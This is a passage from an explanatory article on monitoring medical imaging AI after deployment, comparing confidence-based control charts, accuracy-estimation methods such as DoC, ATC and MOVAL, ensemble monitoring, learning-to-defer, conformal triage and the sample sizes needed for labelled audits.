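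The confidence chart is more sensitive than an accuracy chart would be, because correctness, scored 0 or 1 for each image, varies more than confidence does. Its standard deviation is 0.33 when accuracy is 0.875. Even if radiologists labelled all 400 images, the lower limit for accuracy would be 0.825, and if true accuracy fell three points to 0.845, the weekly figure would drop below that limit in only about 14% of weeks. This is perhaps the best statistical argument for monitoring confidence, though it holds only if accuracy falls when confidence does.

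If the assumptions hold and nothing has changed, the weekly mean drops below the limit by chance about once every 740 weeks. A hospital group with 50 such charts should expect a false alarm about every 15 weeks.

Weekly means often vary more than the formula allows, because pneumonia is more common in winter, for example, or because one patient may have five X-rays in a week. If changes in case mix add as much variation as sampling does, the 0.892 limit produces a false alarm about once in 59 weeks instead of once in 740. A hospital can avoid these extra alarms by calculating the standard error from the spread of the weekly means in the reference period, which should cover at least a full year if the case mix is seasonal.

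Pooling images from several scanners can also hide a problem with one of them. If the hospital has four scanners with 100 images each and mean confidence falls to 0.88 on one, the overall mean drops to 0.9025. The hospital-wide chart would flag this in about 4% of weeks, while a separate chart for that scanner would flag it in 31%.

The hospital should also keep an upper limit, in this case 0.928. Mean confidence could rise because the model is seeing easier cases, but also because it has become more overconfident.

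### Cumulative charts for slow drift

A weekly chart treats each week separately, so it is slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the true mean falls by one standard error, to 0.904, the chart flags 2.3% of weeks and takes an average of 44 weeks to raise an alarm. An ageing X-ray detector or a gradual change in referrals could cause such a drift.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the shortfalls. The hospital first subtracts a small allowance from the reference mean, usually half the fall it wants to detect. Here the allowance is 0.003, which leaves 0.907. Each week, it adds the gap between 0.907 and that week's mean x to a running total, which can't go below zero:

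new total = max(0, old total + 0.907 − x)

The chart raises an alarm when the total exceeds 0.030 (five standard errors). If the true mean is 0.904, the total grows by about 0.003 a week and reaches that limit in about ten weeks. With these settings, false alarms are no more common than on the weekly chart.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is a running mean that gives recent weeks more weight:

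new average = 0.2 × x + 0.8 × old average

This week gets a weight of 0.2, last week 0.16, the week before 0.128, and so on. Averaging over several weeks reduces the noise to a third of its weekly value, so the three-sigma limit rises from 0.892 to 0.904. The table shows both charts over eight weeks of invented data.

| Week | Mean confidence | CUSUM (alarm above 0.030) | EWMA (alarm below 0.904) |
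|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.908 | 0 | 0.9096 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.002 | 0.9087 |
| 3 | 0.906 | 0.003 | 0.9081 |
| 4 | 0.902 | 0.008 | 0.9069 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.012 | 0.9061 |
| 6 | 0.899 | 0.020 | 0.9047 |
| 7 | 0.900 | 0.027 | 0.9038 |
| 8 | 0.897 | 0.037 | 0.9024 |

The EWMA chart raises an alarm in week 7 and the CUSUM chart in week 8, although no single week comes near 0.892. Both charts depend on a fixed reference. If the hospital recalculates its reference mean every month from recent data, a slow drift shifts the reference too, and the charts may never raise an alarm.

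### Correcting for a known gap

A control chart detects a change in confidence, but managers will want to know what it means for accuracy. Mean confidence is a poor answer by itself when the model was overconfident to begin with. The simplest correction starts from the accuracy measured at validation and subtracts the fall in mean confidence since then:

estimated accuracy = known accuracy − (old mean confidence − new mean confidence)

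Another model has a validation accuracy of 0.90 and a mean confidence of 0.94. If its mean confidence falls by 0.03 to 0.91 after deployment, its estimated accuracy is 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method, called Difference of Confidences (DoC).

The subtraction assumes that the model is still overconfident by the same four points. If the gap has grown to seven points, accuracy is actually 0.84. Subtraction still gives a better estimate than uncorrected mean confidence as long as the new gap has the same direction as the old one and is more than half its size. For example, if the gap shrinks from four points to three, mean confidence is too high by three points, while the corrected estimate is too low by only one. Kivimäki and colleagues' claim that subtraction always does worse if the gap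 shrinks is therefore too strong.

The full method of Guillory and colleagues doesn't assume that accuracy and confidence fall by equal amounts. A hospital could apply it as follows:

1. Take labelled images from the reference period and make altered copies, for example with added noise or lower contrast. The diagnoses stay the same.
2. For each set of copies, measure how far mean confidence and accuracy fall.
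3. Fit a line that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence.
4. Apply the line to new, unlabelled images.

If accuracy on the altered copies fell by 1.5 points for every one-point fall in confidence, a three-point fall in confidence would give an estimated accuracy of 0.855 instead of 0.87.

Guillory and colleagues tested these methods on ordinary photographs, using 12 networks and six natural shifts, such as new photographs of the same objects or sketches of them. Assuming that accuracy hadn't changed gave an average error of 23 points. The error was 9.2 points with mean confidence, 7.2 with simple subtraction and 5.0 with the fitted line. These are large improvements, but an error of five points would hide the three-point fall in the example above.

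The fitted line also gave worse estimates than plain mean confidence under two of eight artificial corruptions, both kinds of blur. Even the fitted line was off by 39 points on a set of photographs chosen because networks misclassify them. Those photographs are an extreme case, but they show that a model can misclassify most of its inputs without a matching fall in confidence.

### Counting cases above a cut-off

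Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose a different correction called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which replaces the average confidence with the share of cases whose confidence is above a threshold. The developer chooses the threshold so that this share equals the model's accuracy on the validation data. After deployment, the share of new cases above the threshold is the estimated accuracy.

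In the example week, 350 of 400 effusion predictions were right. The 350th highest confidence score was about 0.75, so t = 0.75. If only 330 images have scores above 0.75 in a later week, the estimated accuracy is 330/400, or 0.825.

Not every prediction with confidence above t is correct. In the example week, about 29 of the 350 predictions above 0.75 were wrong, and about 29 of the 50 below it were right. These two groups cancel out, and the method assumes that they will still do so after a shift. Temperature scaling doesn't change the result in a two-class model, because it doesn't change how the images rank by confidence.

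ATC did much better than its competitors in the tests by Garg and colleagues. On natural shifts of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, mean confidence was off by 6.0 points after temperature scaling, subtraction by 5.8, and ATC by 0.8 to 2.2, depending on the version. The advantage nearly disappeared on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells, where mean confidence was off by 4.8 points, subtraction by 6.0, and ATC by about 4.5. All the methods performed poorly when the test images contained subgroups missing from training, with the better version of ATC off by 7 to 18 points. For an effusion classifier, a comparable change might be the arrival of patients who have had lung surgery, if the training set had none.

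Kivimäki and colleagues found the opposite ranking. In their simpler set-up, ATC was off by 4.9 points after recalibration, compared with 1.3 for mean confidence, and it increasingly underestimated accuracy as their simulated calibrated data shifted. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose the model is calibrated and its confidence on 20 images falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The hospital should expect two more errors, so accuracy falls by half a point. But all 20 images cross t = 0.75, so the ATC estimate falls by five points. If confidence on 300 images instead falls from 0.97 to 0.90, accuracy falls by more than five points and the ATC estimate doesn't change.

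The exaggerated response to images near the cut-off is a fault when the model is calibrated, but it may help when the model is overconfident and its accuracy falls faster than its confidence. This could explain why ATC did so well on the photographs. A hospital that can't tell which case applies could calculate both estimates and treat a large difference between them as a reason to collect labels.

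No method of this kind works for every shift. Garg and colleagues prove that unlabelled data can't determine accuracy without some assumption about how the data have changed. Suppose a hospital's X-rays are either hazy or clear. In the reference period, 100 of 400 images are hazy, and the model calls them effusions, with 60% accuracy. The other 300 are clear, and it calls them negative, with 95% accuracy. Later, the hospital gets 200 of each.

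If a hazy image still has a 60% chance of showing an effusion (covariate shift), the model is right 120 + 190 = 310 times, an accuracy of 0.775. If effusions have instead become more common (prevalence shift), more of the hazy images show effusions, and Bayes' rule gives about 334 right answers, an accuracy of 0.834. The images and confidence scores are the same in both cases, so a mean confidence calibrated in the reference period is 0.775 in both. That is correct for covariate shift but about six points too low for prevalence shift.

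### Separate corrections for each class

The corrections above treat positive and negative predictions alike, so they can be wrong for both if the model is overconfident about the common class and underconfident about the rare one. MOVAL, a software tool from Li and colleagues, instead calculates the DoC gap, the temperature or the ATC cut-off separately for each predicted class.

Suppose the effusion classifier made 60 positive and 340 negative predictions in the example week.

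| Prediction | Images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| No effusion | 340 | 0.947 | 0.897 | −0.05 |
| All | 400 | 0.91 | 0.875 | −0.035 |

If the number of positive predictions doubles to 120 and each class keeps its confidence and accuracy, mean confidence falls to 0.873. The single correction then gives an estimated accuracy of 0.838, while the separate corrections give the correct value of 0.853.

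The difference is larger for sensitivity, the share of effusions that the model finds. A hospital can estimate sensitivity without labels by dividing the sum of p over the positive predictions by the sum of p over all images. In the example week, the positive predictions contribute 60 × 0.70 = 42 expected effusions and the negative ones 340 × 0.053 = 18, so the estimate is 42/60, or 0.70. The model actually found 45 of 80 effusions, a sensitivity of 0.56. The estimate is off by 14 points, compared with 3.5 points for overall accuracy, because a small error in p across the 340 images predicted negative adds up to 17 uncounted effusions. Separate corrections remove this error in the reference period, but an unknown amount of it may return after a shift.

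Li and colleagues tested the tool on skin lesions in seven categories. They trained a network on one public collection and applied it to seven others from different institutions. Uncorrected mean confidence was off by an average of 20.8 points. Class-wise correction reduced the error of DoC only slightly, from 15.3 to 15.1 points, but it reduced the error of ATC from 8.3 to 6.0 and that of ATC with temperature scaling from 6.9 to 4.7. The MOVAL Ensemble, which averages several corrected methods, was off by 3.9 points.

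The paper's introduction reports a 43% reduction in error for real-world classification, which matches the fall from 6.9 to 3.9 points. Over all three classification tasks, two of which use small photographs with artificial corruptions, the error fell from 4.86 to 3.09 points, or 36.4%. These reductions depend on the choice of baseline. On the skin lesions, a version of ATC that used a different confidence score, energy, was off by only 4.9 points without class-wise correction, so the ensemble's error was about 20% lower. Li and colleagues also used different combinations of methods for different tasks, and a hospital would have to choose one without knowing which works best on its own patients.

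Accuracy was also the easiest measure to estimate. Across the three tasks, the ensemble's estimates were off by an average of 15.8 points for sensitivity and 24.1 points for positive predictive value. The sensitivity estimate improves on earlier methods, but a 15.8-point error makes it almost useless for deciding whether a model misses too many effusions.

The tool needs only about 60 labelled validation images per class for stable results. Li and colleagues designed it for scanner and protocol changes, and they assume the definition of disease stays the same and patients come from a similar population. They recommend a manual review when estimated performance drops below the acceptable level, when different confidence scores give very different estimates, or when the estimated prevalence moves far from its value in the validation data.

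### Band shares and review workload

A single average can hide an important change in the staff's workload. Suppose the hospital sends every image with a confidence below 0.70 for a full reading. Over the reference period, these images average 8% of the total (the week in the first table was slightly higher, at 10%), so radiologists read 32 a week. If the share rises to 14%, they read 56. At five minutes each, the 24 extra images add two hours of work a week.

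The mean may barely change when this happens. If confidence on the 24 extra images drops from about 0.80 to 0.65, mean confidence falls by 0.009, to 0.901, which is well above the lower limit of 0.892. The weekly chart would flag this drop in about 7% of weeks. If 24 images lose 0.20 each while 240 others gain 0.02 each, the mean doesn't change.

The hospital should therefore chart the share of images in each band next to the mean. The method is the p-chart, which factories use for the share of defective items. Here an image counts as "defective" if it scores below 0.70, so the chart needs no diagnoses. With a reference share of 8%, the standard error for 400 images is

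√(0.08 × 0.92 / 400) = 0.0136

and the upper limit is 0.08 + 3 × 0.0136 = 0.121, or 48 images. A rise to 14% would cross that limit in about 86% of weeks. The band chart isn't always the more sensitive one, though. If all 300 images in the top band slipped from 0.97 to 0.93, the mean would drop by 0.03 and the number of reviews wouldn't change.

Under fixed thresholds, radiologists are likely to notice drift as extra work before anyone has measured a fall in accuracy. If the department has time for 40 full readings a week but needs 56, 16 go unread each week and the backlog reaches 64 after four weeks. The department will probably respond by reading faster or lowering the threshold, and both weaken the review just when the model may be making more mistakes. A department that uses a review band therefore needs a plan for higher volume, such as a second reader on call.

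A rise in reviews doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. The hospital may have opened a clinic for patients with complicated chest disease, whose X-rays are harder to read, and the model's lower confidence for them may be correct. Breaking the figures down by scanner, ward and software version can narrow down the cause, and a labelled audit can then show whether accuracy has changed.

Departments with a fixed review quota don't get this warning. If staff always read the 32 images with the lowest confidence scores and 56 now score below 0.70, the hospital releases the other 24 without a full reading. Such a department can plot the highest confidence score among the images it reviews each week. That score would be about 0.70 in the reference period, and a steady fall would show that the quota no longer covers every image below 0.70.

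## The view that confidence should come from outside the model

Review bands and control charts both use the model's own score, which some commercial products don't show. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) set out to monitor one such product, a program that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Its output is a yes or no, with the suspicious slices marked, and its maker hasn't disclosed its design or training data. Most methods for estimating a model's uncertainty need its training data, weights or intermediate outputs, so a hospital can't use them on such a product.

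Even a visible score can be high when the model is wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits of AI models that answer questions about brain MRI scans, in which mean confidence on wrong answers ranged from 0.82 to 0.97. If clinicians reviewed only answers scoring below 0.80, they would probably miss many errors.

A model's confidence score also doesn't measure how accurate the clinician would be on the same case. Review adds errors where the radiologist is less accurate than the model, and the hospital can't identify those cases from the model's score, even if the score is perfectly calibrated. Supporters of outside confidence therefore want to judge each prediction with information that the model doesn't have.

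### Agreement among five models

Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) uses other models to estimate confidence in a commercial detector's answers. Fang and colleagues trained five networks of different designs on 18,370 labelled head CT scans from a public competition. Each network gives its own yes or no for every scan, and the software counts how many match the detector's answer. The count places that answer in one of three confidence groups, with different cutoffs for positive and negative answers.

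| Detector's answer | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No haemorrhage | 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | 0 agree |

Each group has a suggested action, which *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes as proceeding with certainty, taking a closer look, or seeking a second opinion. In the decreased group, the radiologist might disregard the detector's answer and read the scan as usual.

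Fang and colleagues chose the limits with expert radiologists, based on the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement. A negative result gets a warning only if all five networks contradict it. If four of the five predict a haemorrhage and the detector doesn't, the scan still counts as "similar confidence".

They tested the system on 2,919 scans from Stanford, 45% of which showed a haemorrhage.

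| Agreement | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| Four or fewer agree | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

Agreement clearly separates safer answers from riskier ones. But in 138 cases, all five networks agreed with the detector's wrong answer. These cases make up 4.7% of the scans (the preprint reports 4%) and 23% of the detector's 592 errors. The preprint's counts match its totals only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the detector's answers, in which case 117 of the 138 were missed haemorrhages.

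Independent errors would almost never coincide like this. If each network were wrong on 20% of scans, independently of the others, the chance of all five sharing a given error would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Even if each were wrong 40% of the time, all five would share only about six of the 592 errors. The networks failed together because the same scans were hard for all of them, mostly those with very faint bleeding or with features that looked like bleeding. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence. The networks also learned from the same scans, and the detector may have too, but its training data are secret.

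### Errors caught and false alarms

To weigh the benefit of the warnings, Fang and colleagues assumed that a radiologist corrects every error in the decreased group. They counted each correct detector answer in that group as a false alarm. They then resampled the scans to simulate three prevalence levels.

| Prevalence | Detector's answer | Relative gain in accuracy | False-alarm rate | Errors caught per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans |
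|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Haemorrhage | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| 30% | No haemorrhage | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | Haemorrhage | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 5 |
| 15% | No haemorrhage | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | Haemorrhage | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1 |
| 5% | No haemorrhage | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

The last two columns convert the published rates into approximate counts, using the detector's sensitivity of 59.5% and specificity of 96.3%. The published rates can't be compared directly because the gain is relative to the detector's accuracy on that kind of answer, while the false-alarm rate appears to be a share of all scans. At 30% prevalence, there is about one false alarm for each error caught among positive answers, even though the published gain (4.7%) is much larger than the false-alarm rate (0.89%).

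Fang and colleagues conclude that warnings on negative answers are worthwhile only at 30% prevalence, but this depends on how harmful a missed haemorrhage is. At 5% prevalence, the warnings find about 4 missed haemorrhages in 18 extra reviews, which is worthwhile for a hospital willing to do 100 reviews to prevent one miss.

The low number of warnings is a bigger weakness. The published rates imply that a missed haemorrhage was slightly more likely to get a reassuring label than a warning, since 22% of them were in the increased group and only about 19% were in the decreased group.

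Hospitals also need to measure their own prevalence before they choose limits. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, which summarises the version published in npj Digital Medicine in October 2025, says the prevalence at which negative warnings were useful is typical of emergency departments. In the preprint's own count of 8,935 scans, 35% of in-patient scans showed haemorrhages, but only 6.5% of emergency scans did.

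### Agreement as a drift signal

Fang and colleagues also propose tracking agreement by day, week or month, because a shift could mean that the patients, scanners or clinical workflow have changed, but they did not test this. A hospital could use the p-chart described earlier, even for a product that shows no confidence score. All five networks agreed with the detector on 55% of the test scans, so with 400 scans a week the chart's lower limit would be about 48%.

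The chart would miss a failure if a new scanner made the detector and the five networks fail on the same scans, because their agreement wouldn't change. It would raise a false alarm if the scanner caused errors only in the five networks, and the hospital would then investigate a detector that still works. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, address false alarms with D3M, another monitor based on disagreement between models. They tested it on standard benchmarks and a large hospital dataset from internal medicine, and report few false alarms under shifts that leave performance intact.

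### Learning when the clinician does better

Agreement between models still gives no information about the clinician. Learning-to-defer methods add this information by training a program to choose between the model and a human expert for each case. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to Madras and colleagues (2018), who wanted to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and models, and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who trained the classifier and the deferral rule together. Hospitals usually can't train the two together when the classifier is a commercial product, because regulation or the maker's property rights prevent them from changing it.

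CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), from Google and DeepMind, leaves the classifier unchanged. For each past case, it needs the model's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy, but not the images. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how CoDoC compares the model with the clinician at every score.

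Deferral changes the result only when the clinician disagrees with the model. Where the model predicts disease, handing over a case helps if the clinician correctly clears a healthy patient and does harm if the clinician misses a diseased one. For a narrow range of scores, the net benefit is

(1 − λ) × H − λ × D

H is the share of all healthy patients who score in that range and whom the clinician clears. D is the share of all diseased patients who score in that range and whom the clinician misses. The hospital picks λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity. CoDoC defers to the clinician where the calculated result is positive. For negative predictions, the roles of H and D are reversed. The benefit of deferral is then the diseased patients the clinician finds, and the drawback is the healthy patients the clinician wrongly flags.

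Suppose the effusion hospital has records of 1,000 X-rays, 200 of them with an effusion, and sets λ to 0.5. Among the images that scored between 0.60 and 0.70, the radiologist correctly cleared 12 healthy patients and missed 2 effusions. Deferral would add 12/800, or 1.5 points, to specificity and take 2/200, or 1 point, from sensitivity. The net benefit is 0.25 points, so these images go to the radiologist. Between 0.90 and 1.00, the radiologist cleared 3 healthy patients and missed 5 effusions. Deferral there would add 0.4 points to specificity and take 2.5 points from sensitivity, so the hospital uses the model's answer. If λ rises to 0.7, the hospital also uses the model's answers for the first range.

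The scores don't have to be calibrated, because CoDoC learns from past records how often the model and the clinician were right at each score. With few records, a handful of unusual patients can determine who handles a whole range of scores, so CoDoC smooths the distributions of scores before comparing them. Dvijotham and colleagues found that this gave nearly the same results as a direct search for the best thresholds when there were many past cases, and better results when there were few.

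### CoDoC on past mammograms and chest X-rays

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a cancer confirmed within 39 months. Two readers examine each mammogram there, with a third opinion if needed. When CoDoC deferred to that process, specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, sensitivity stayed about the same, and readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the preprint imply about 21%.

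They also describe a single-reader version, which needed 0.15 readings per woman, as more accurate than double reading. Its specificity was slightly higher, at 96.5%, but its sensitivity was lower, at 64.4% against 67.6%, or about 13 fewer cancers found out of 414. A screening programme would hardly call this an improvement without weighing those cancers against the time saved.

The tuberculosis test is more useful for a hospital deciding whether to defer at all. It covered 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka, whose chest X-rays had been read by radiologists and by five commercial programs. CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points over three of the programs alone, but it did not improve the other two, which were the most accurate. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues fitted up to ten deferral ranges on the test cases themselves, the best possible result was close to that of the program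 alone. If a model does better than the available radiologists at almost every confidence score, no rule based on that score can gain much by deferring.

CoDoC needs records from the hospital where it will be used. A mammography model performed worse on women from a US screening centre that had supplied none of its training data. After tuning on cases from that centre, CoDoC improved specificity by 3.2 points over the radiologists, with 55% fewer readings and no significant loss of sensitivity. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) say in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that a few hundred examples are typically enough.

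All these results come from past cases. Dvijotham and Cemgil state that the research did not take place in real clinical settings, and Google funded the study. The simulations assume that a radiologist would read a deferred case the same way as in the old records. This may be wrong, because *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites an experiment in which clinicians missed more diagnoses after learning that a model had abstained.

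Other tests of learning to defer have had mixed results. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to the deferral rule. For pleural effusion, the new rule deferred 36% of patients instead of 69% at the same F1 score, a combined measure of sensitivity and positive predictive value. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a decision program for staging liver fibrosis cut the need for radiologist assessment by 74% to 92%.

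Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, found less benefit on 324 chest X-rays with readings from real radiologists. The AI program was right on 92.0% of the findings and the radiologists on 91.9%. A rule that chose between them also reached 92.0%. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the rule had a third option of deferring to the radiologist and showing them the AI's answer.

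That gain may have little to do with confidence in individual cases. A version of the rule that received only the name of the disease, without the image or the AI's output, also reached 97.5%. It could learn only who does better on each disease, and a hospital could put that in a short list. Sun and colleagues had to pool up to ten radiologists into one average reader, so the result may not hold for any single radiologist.

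### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal triage, described by Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, takes its outside information from a calibration set of recent local cases with known diagnoses. Like the gray-zone method of Kim and colleagues, it sets two cut-offs from the hospital's target predictive values and leaves an uncertain group between them. The gray-zone method accepts a cut-off if the labelled cases meet the target, while conformal triage also accounts for the possibility that they met it by chance.

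Suppose the hospital wants no more than 1% missed effusions among the X-rays it releases as negative. It finds 200 calibration cases below a possible cut-off, and none has an effusion. That isn't enough, because if the true rate were 1%, 200 cases would still include no effusions 13% of the time. With 299 cases, the chance falls just below 5%. For each cut-off in a grid, the software calculates the highest error rate that is still plausible given the errors in the calibration set, and it accepts the cut-off only if that rate meets the target.

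The table gives the number of calibration cases a group must contain for 95% certainty.

| Target predictive value | With no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If the hospital wants 95% certainty for both groups together, it has to divide the 5% risk between them, which raises these numbers. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works or whether its scores are calibrated, but a poor model leaves more patients in the uncertain group.

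Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on a program that detects brain abnormalities in CT scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. They set the cut-offs using 3,000 of 9,122 scans and tested them on the rest. With targets of 90% for positive predictive value and 95% for negative predictive value, the method left 14% of scans uncertain. False positives fell from 233 (45% of positive calls) to 8 (5%).

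Part of that fall comes from fewer positive calls. The percentages imply that positive calls fell from about 520 to about 160, and correct positive calls from about 285 to about 150. The patients who lost a correct positive call are no longer in the group that radiologists would read first.

The guarantee also requires the calibration cases and the new patients to be exchangeable, meaning that they could swap places without changing the statistics. The model's training patients can be very different, as long as the calibration cases match the new ones. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the cut-offs to a second set of 827 scans, negative predictive value fell short of the target, even though both sets came from the same hospital. They attribute this to the labels. A senior neuroradiologist had examined every scan in the second set, while the first set's labels came from written reports,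 which had probably missed some abnormalities.

Fixed cut-offs that a neuroradiologist designed by hand had a positive predictive value of 92% on the 827 scans but 70% on the larger collection.

A change in prevalence alone can break the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that conformal methods lose their promised coverage when either the images or the mix of diagnoses changes. If the effusion hospital sets its release limit at 20% prevalence, so that 1% of released cases are missed effusions, and then uses that limit on the heart-failure ward at 40% prevalence, the share missed rises to 2.6% by Bayes' rule. The hospital can correct for this by reweighting its calibration cases, but only if it has noticed the change and knows the new prevalence.

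### What each method costs a hospital

| Method | The product must supply | The hospital must supply |
|---|---|---|
| EMM | a yes or no | thousands of labelled scans and five trained networks |
| CoDoC | a numerical score | past cases with scores, clinicians' readings and confirmed diagnoses |
| Conformal triage | a numerical score | recent local cases with confirmed diagnoses |

Only EMM works with a product that hides its score, and it needs the most data. Fang and colleagues could use a public collection, but many diseases have none as large. In the preprint, the benefit of more training data levelled off after about 10,000 scans. The later policy brief gives a lower figure of about a quarter of the collection, or 4,600. At 400 X-rays a week, the effusion hospital would need 12 to 25 weeks of fully labelled images. The brief also reports that performance differed by gender, age and race,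 so each hospital would have to check performance in its own patient groups.

CoDoC can start from old records, as long as clinicians made their readings without seeing the model's answer. Keeping it up to date is harder. Once the hospital releases some cases on the model's answer alone, new records of radiologists' readings cover only the deferred cases. If the radiologists improve or the model gets worse at high scores, those records won't show that the released cases now need a reader. To detect this, the hospital would have to keep sending a random sample of released cases to radiologists and following up the diagnoses.

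Conformal triage doesn't need clinicians' readings, but it does need recent labels. The effusion hospital would take seven and a half weeks to collect 3,000 X-rays, the number of scans in the Massachusetts test, and would then need time to confirm each diagnosis. It could repeat this every year, or after each change of scanner or software. Between calibrations, the guarantee holds only if new patients still resemble the calibration cases, and checking the predictive values for new patients requires more confirmed diagnoses.

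## The view that monitoring needs labelled cases and formal tests

Many hospitals check their models against confirmed diagnoses only occasionally. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that clinicians who occasionally check average performance by hand may notice a decline only after it has harmed patients. They cite a review of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only 9% of which had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

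Proponents of this view want hospitals to treat monitoring as hypothesis testing. Before looking at any data, the hospital decides how large a decline in the model's performance it will tolerate, how often the test may raise a false alarm (the type I error rate), and how often it may miss a real decline (the type II error rate). A test's power is the share of real declines it detects.

A control chart for mean confidence also has a known false-alarm rate, but only for changes in confidence. To work out how often the chart would miss a fall in accuracy, the hospital would need labelled cases from its new patients to learn how accuracy and confidence change together.

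### Which tests need labels

Of the five tests that Dolin and colleagues set out in detail, only the first works without established diagnoses.

| Test | What the hospital compares | Diagnoses needed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | images and patient details, before and after deployment | none |
| Concept shift | images, patient details and diagnoses together | both periods |
| Performance deviation | the fall in performance with a tolerated fall | both periods |
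| Specification threshold | current performance with a fixed minimum | current period |
| Correctness | which kinds of patient the model gets right and wrong | both periods |

The correctness test can find problems that don't show up in average accuracy. If accuracy rises from 90% to 94% in outpatients and falls from 90% to 86% in an equal number of inpatients, overall accuracy stays at 90%. Dolin and colleagues add a test of the mix of diagnoses for prevalence shift, and note that a hospital can estimate the size of such a shift from unlabelled predictions.

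In their scheme, the hospital first tests for a change in the data, then tests performance if it finds one. This order saves labels, but waiting for an alarm from the label-free covariate test is risky. When the radiology department starts counting a trace of fluid as an effusion, the images look the same, so that test has nothing to detect. Labelled audits therefore need to be scheduled independently of its alarms.

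The performance deviation test can't demonstrate sustained performance as Dolin and colleagues set it up, although they also describe it as useful for that. Performance is assumed to be acceptable unless there is enough evidence against it, so a hospital with too few labels will nearly always pass. With ten labelled cases, a test of this kind against a fixed accuracy of 90% would detect a fall to 85% only about 5% of the time. A hospital that wants to show its model still works should reverse the test and start from the assumption that accuracy is 85% or lower. If accuracy is 90%, the hospital needs about 280 labelled cases for an 80% chance of rejecting that assumption.

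### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the hospital installs a better effusion classifier, with an accuracy of 90%, and wants to detect a fall to 85%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants 80% power. The usual formula for the number of randomly chosen cases is

n = (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 252

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. With 250 cases, the hospital raises an alarm if accuracy in the audit is below 0.869, which means 33 or more errors. Because errors come in whole numbers, the actual rates differ slightly from these targets. An alarm at 33 errors gives a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Waiting for 34 lowers that to about 4% but also lowers the power to about 76%.

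| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Cases for 80% power | Cases for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 102 |
| 85% | 253 | 362 |
| 87% | 670 | 950 |
| 88% | 1,471 | 2,070 |

A radiologist needs about 21 hours to label 250 cases at five minutes each. Detecting a two-point fall takes nearly six times as many labels, which few departments would have time to collect every month.

These figures are for the specification threshold test, in which 90% is a fixed requirement. If the hospital instead compares a sample from the reference period with a current one, it needs about 540 cases in each, because both samples contain chance variation. If it also tolerates a two-point fall and wants to show that the real fall is larger, it needs about 1,500 in each.

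Repeated audits raise more false alarms. A hospital that tests every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. To keep that yearly chance at 5%, it would have to test at about the 0.4% level each month, which takes about 480 cases per audit.

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. To detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, the hospital needs 69 patients with an effusion. That means labelling about 345 randomly chosen X-rays at 20% prevalence, or about 1,380 at 5%. The audit should also record each confidence score, because calibration can worsen while the model still ranks patients well. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which this happened over nine years.

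The labels can be wrong. If the auditors mislabel 3% of images at random, a model that is 90% accurate appears to be 87.6% accurate, and the chance of a false alarm rises from about 5% to about a third. A hospital can reduce this problem by using two readers or a later CT scan, or by setting its minimum accuracy with labels of the same quality.

### Why reviewed cases are a biased sample

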